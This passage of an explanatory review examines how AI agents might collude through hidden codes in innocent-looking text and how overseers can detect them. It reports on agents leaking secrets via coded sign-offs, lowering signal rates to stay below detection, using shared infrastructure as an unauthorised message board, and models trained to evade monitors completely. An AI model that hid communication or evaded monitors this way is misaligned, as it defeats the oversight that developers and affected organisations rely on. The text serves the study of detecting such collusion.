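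An overseer needs the history of messages and outcomes to counter a private code, and this may be hard to get when the agents belong to different organisations. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) covers agents that meet on a shared platform, where no organisation can inspect another's models or private instructions. An overseer there may not see all the messages.

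The organisation whose secret is leaking may be better placed to detect a hidden code, because it knows the secrets and can check whether particular wordings matched them. In the incident-report experiment, the security company could do this with its own agent's record. The customer's record did not contain the true answer after a wrong guess, and Dineen and colleagues leave open whether agents could work out past secrets from their own histories.

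Clearing the agents' records would also disrupt a code, but it would erase whatever they had legitimately learned about working together. The clearing would have to happen often, because the receiver needed only the latest eight rounds to read an established code.

No overseer can detect a perfectly secure code just by reading the messages. Denamganaï argues that evidence of such a code must therefore come from something the message does not determine, such as the partner's action or its response to an altered message. A company can also prevent the leak by keeping the secret from the sender or limiting what the receiver can do with it.

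Imperfect codes leave statistical traces, but agents can make these fainter by signalling less often. Ghanem predicts that below some rate of hidden communication, a detector with no access to the models will do no better than chance. The results in Ghanem's paper are placeholders, so this is still a theoretical argument, not an experimental finding.

The office sign-offs illustrate the trade-off. Using the code in every notice cut the share ending in "Kind regards" from 90 to 50 per cent and gave the warden 0.53 bits of evidence per notice. Suppose it now uses the code in only one notice in ten, on dates that the warden does not know. "Kind regards" then appears 86 per cent of the time, and the evidence per notice falls to

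0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.86) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.14) ≈ 0.0105 bits.

The office sends a tenth as many secrets per notice but reveals only a fiftieth as much evidence, so the warden needs about 1,000 notices, instead of 20, to collect the same 10.6 bits of evidence. By then the office has passed on about 100 secrets instead of 20.

### Discounting a result because the overseer was weak

When a particular signal gets past a word filter, we usually learn little about whether it would get past a competent overseer. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, separated the blackjack games with signalling from the honest ones without a mistake once it had seen examples of similar signals.

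But a future overseer may also be weak compared with the agents it reads, because the models developers trust to oversee may be older or smaller than the newest agent. In the roadmap, people do the reading when there are few cases and trusted AI systems do it at scale, though those systems may understand less than people do. Developers could match the agent's skill by using a copy of it as the overseer, but if they distrust the agent, they have the same reason to distrust the copy.

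A less capable overseer can partly compensate with better information. When Sonnet sent ready-made sentences to GPT-5.6 Sol, a simple tally of past successes decoded them almost as well as Sol did. Lower capability matters more when the agents use obscure knowledge or subtle hints, because the overseer then has to understand the text as well as they do.

Better oversight may also change which signal is worth using. In the tender case, an uncaught disclosure earns the agents 10 points and honesty earns 6 on average. Hinting earns 10 − 20p if the overseer catches a fraction p of the hints. Suppose the overseer never catches a private code, but the code works only a fraction q of the time because the agents have not fully agreed on it. If the receiver otherwise guesses, the code earns

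10q + 6(1 − q) = 6 + 4q.

Hinting therefore pays better only while

p < (1 − q)/5.

If a code works half the time, the agents do better to switch from hints to the code once the overseer catches more than one hint in ten, and even a code that rarely works earns them more than honesty does.

The same formula shows why agents may never switch to a code. Before they have one, q is zero, so trying a code earns no more than honesty and training has nothing to reinforce. Roger's film-review models never got past this stage. A partly open signal could help agents get past it, as may have happened when Farquhar and colleagues trained their loan model for longer. Agents that learn from a record of individual successes, like Sol, can also develop a code without a partly open signal.

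The roadmap predicts that the result will depend partly on what the overseer penalises. Penalising a model for discussing particular topics might lead it to develop new ways of talking about them, which a reader could at least recognise as strange. Penalising anything suspicious or incomprehensible might instead favour steganography, because the text then has to look normal. Developers could create similar pressure without using the overseer's verdicts in training, because if they fix every problem the overseer finds, any that remain will be ones it cannot detect.

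These arguments concern future signals, but a signal that gets past a weak overseer can also do harm now. In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) starts from the older problem of stopping a program from leaking the confidential data it handles. One answer is to limit how much information can get out, but he argues that this need not limit the harm when the sender and receiver are strategic agents, because they can use a tiny channel to send the fact that matters most.

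In the tender, the supplier can charge the city more if it learns a single bit, that it has no rival, whether from a coded sign-off or from the sentence "No other firm has made an offer". The kind of signal therefore determines what the city should repair, but not how much money the city loses. Anwar and colleagues likewise point out that the steganographic gap depends on how useful the hidden information is, so a single decisive bit can produce a large gap.

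### Treating a fooled filter as a warning

A fooled filter is not an early sign of undetectable collusion, because agents need only a substitute to get around a banned word. To create an undetectable code, they must agree on an arbitrary meaning, keep the text looking innocent and still communicate reliably. Models have often managed one of these without the others. GPT-5.6 Luna, for instance, wrote summaries that the overseer nearly always approved, but the receiver learned nothing from them.

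Models may also reveal that they are trying to hide something. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) examines seven reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Monitors could detect hiding fairly well when an instruction or a stated incentive in the prompt directly pressured a model to do it. This held even when the prompt told the model to conceal its reason, because the instructions appeared in the model's written reasoning. In earlier tests that the paper reviews, models evaded a monitor only when they had detailed strategies or repeated attempts.

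These findings are less reassuring about signals that arise without an instruction. As its title indicates, the same paper argues that monitoring can be unreliable when the influence on the model is implicit. Sol could not have leaked an instruction to hide a signal in the incident reports, because nobody gave it one and its instructions forbade codes. Its reasoning might still have revealed the code, but the overseer read only the report and the proposed summary.

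Training can also produce much stronger evasion than a prompt can. The roadmap describes tests in which Emmons and colleagues gave models increasing amounts of help to evade a monitor. They explained the monitoring, suggested strategies, provided unmonitored space for planning and used automated searches for better methods. Finally, they trained the models against the monitor with reinforcement learning, and with enough training the models could evade it completely. A model that gets around a word filter under similar pressure is therefore an easy case, and much more serious failures are possible.

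According to the roadmap, how much help testers should give a model before concluding that it cannot evade its overseer depends on when the overseer has to work. If the overseer must work after release, testers should provide every kind of help that a prompt can contain, because models in wide use will come across descriptions of codes, including published research. If it only has to work during testing before release, developers can keep such descriptions away from the model or give the overseer the same information. Nobody yet has a rigorous way to compare the pressure in a deliberate test with the pressure in the model's ordinary training.

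Agents can also coordinate without hiding anything in innocent text. Dineen and colleagues mention a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, in which agents with separate tasks used shared infrastructure as an unauthorised message board. Preventing this requires controlling where agents can write, which an overseer that reads only their approved messages would not do.

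### Telling a hidden code from a difference in ability

To judge either inference, an experimenter needs to know whether the overseer lacked skill or lacked a code. Anwar and colleagues show with a small example that one sentinel cannot settle this. Let Y be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the text be a number

Z = Y + ε,

where ε is random noise from a standard normal distribution. There is no hidden message. A receiver that guesses 1 whenever Z is above one half is right about 69 per cent of the time. A sentinel too limited to use Z always guesses 1 and is right half the time. The receiver gains 0.19 and the sentinel gains nothing, so the steganographic gap is 0.19.

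A weak sentinel can also produce the opposite error. Anwar and colleagues encoded varying shares of a model's reasoning with a simple letter cipher. When they encoded only a small share, a 3-billion-parameter sentinel gained more from the text than the 14-billion-parameter receiver did, because the sentinel started out worse at the problems. The gap was therefore negative, even though the cipher hid some of the words.

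Their remedy is to check whether the gap persists against more capable sentinels. An experimenter should also test each sentinel on a plain version of the text to measure how much it gains when nothing is hidden.

Suppose the receiver gains 0.5 from a suspect text, and three increasingly capable sentinels gain 0.2, 0.35 and 0.5 from the plain version. If each sentinel gains as much from the suspect text as from the plain version, ability explains the gap between the sentinels and the receiver, which disappears when the sentinel is as capable as the receiver. If all three gain only about 0.02 from the suspect text, more ability isn't helping, and the receiver probably knows something they don't.

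A shrinking gap is harder to interpret, because a stronger sentinel may have broken a real code. Sentinels that reasoned for longer broke the codewords for heads and tails. Weaker overseers would still be unable to read such a code, which matters if a company can afford only those.

It also helps to vary what the sentinels know separately from how capable they are. Tailor and colleagues did this with models that were trying to receive messages, not police them. Two models read the same 72 texts, all written by Gemini 3.5 Flash. Both knew the coding rule but not how Gemini had applied it. For example, they might know the message was in binary, but not that odd and even word lengths stood for the digits. Tailor and colleagues then told the models how to extract the symbols and, in a separate test, gave them the correct symbols.

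| Reader | Messages recovered with the rule only | With extraction instructions | With the correct symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 of 72 | 57 of 72 | 56 of 72 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 16 of 72 | 30 of 72 | 72 of 72 |

Claude did worse than GPT-5.4-mini with the rule alone and much better with the extraction instructions. GPT-5.4-mini could turn symbols into a message perfectly but had trouble finding them in the text, and the instructions made it miss eight messages it had recovered without them. Ranking sentinels by general ability could therefore put them in the wrong order for a particular code. Testing only one level of help could also make a sentinel that lacks instructions look unskilled.

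The secrets should be hard to guess. In another test, Tailor and colleagues changed one letter of the hidden message in each of 58 texts. Gemini still gave the original message in 44 cases and the edited one in four. When they replaced the whole message, it gave the new one in 48 of 49 cases. Gemini may have been treating the one-letter edits as spelling mistakes and correcting them. A capable sentinel could similarly seem to break a code by reading part of a message and guessing the rest. Guessing is harder if the experimenter picks the secrets at random.

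Experimenters can also vary the shared history, as Dineen and colleagues did when they removed the receiver's record. But a history only helps a reader that can learn from it, and Claude Sonnet 5 apparently learned nothing from its record as the receiver. Before concluding that a history is uninformative, an experimenter should check that the reader can learn a known code from a similar history.

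Denamganaï proposes using a series of outsiders to separate several explanations, but has not yet tested this. One outsider would see what the original saw, plus a summary of the pair's past exchanges. Another would be a model from a different company, shown only what the original saw.

If the score falls to zero when the outsider has the summary, the code probably depended on shared history. If the score rises with the other company's model, copies of the partner's model may share habits that help them read the code. If it stays the same throughout, the pair probably has a private key or instruction. Giving the outsider the exact messages and outcomes would be a better test, because a summary could omit the small differences in wording that carried the signal.

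An overseer that refuses to answer can spoil any of these comparisons, as GPT-5 did when it returned empty answers to enciphered text. Including models from several companies makes this problem easier to notice, but a model from the sender's own family may be best at reading the messages, as Gemini was in Tailor and colleagues' tests. Claude and GPT-5.4-mini did well only when the encoded message appeared openly as a string of characters, so they could decode a message once they found it.

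A series of sentinels shows who can read a given set of texts, but agents may change their code once an overseer catches them. Ghanem's planned experiment would let agents revise their encoding over successive rounds to evade whatever the detector had learned, and the detector would face only encodings absent from its training. It would have to keep false alarms to 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent of innocent cases, so it could not succeed by flagging everything. The agents would adapt through what they read and remember, without further training, so even a detector that kept up with them might fail against agents trained to evade it.
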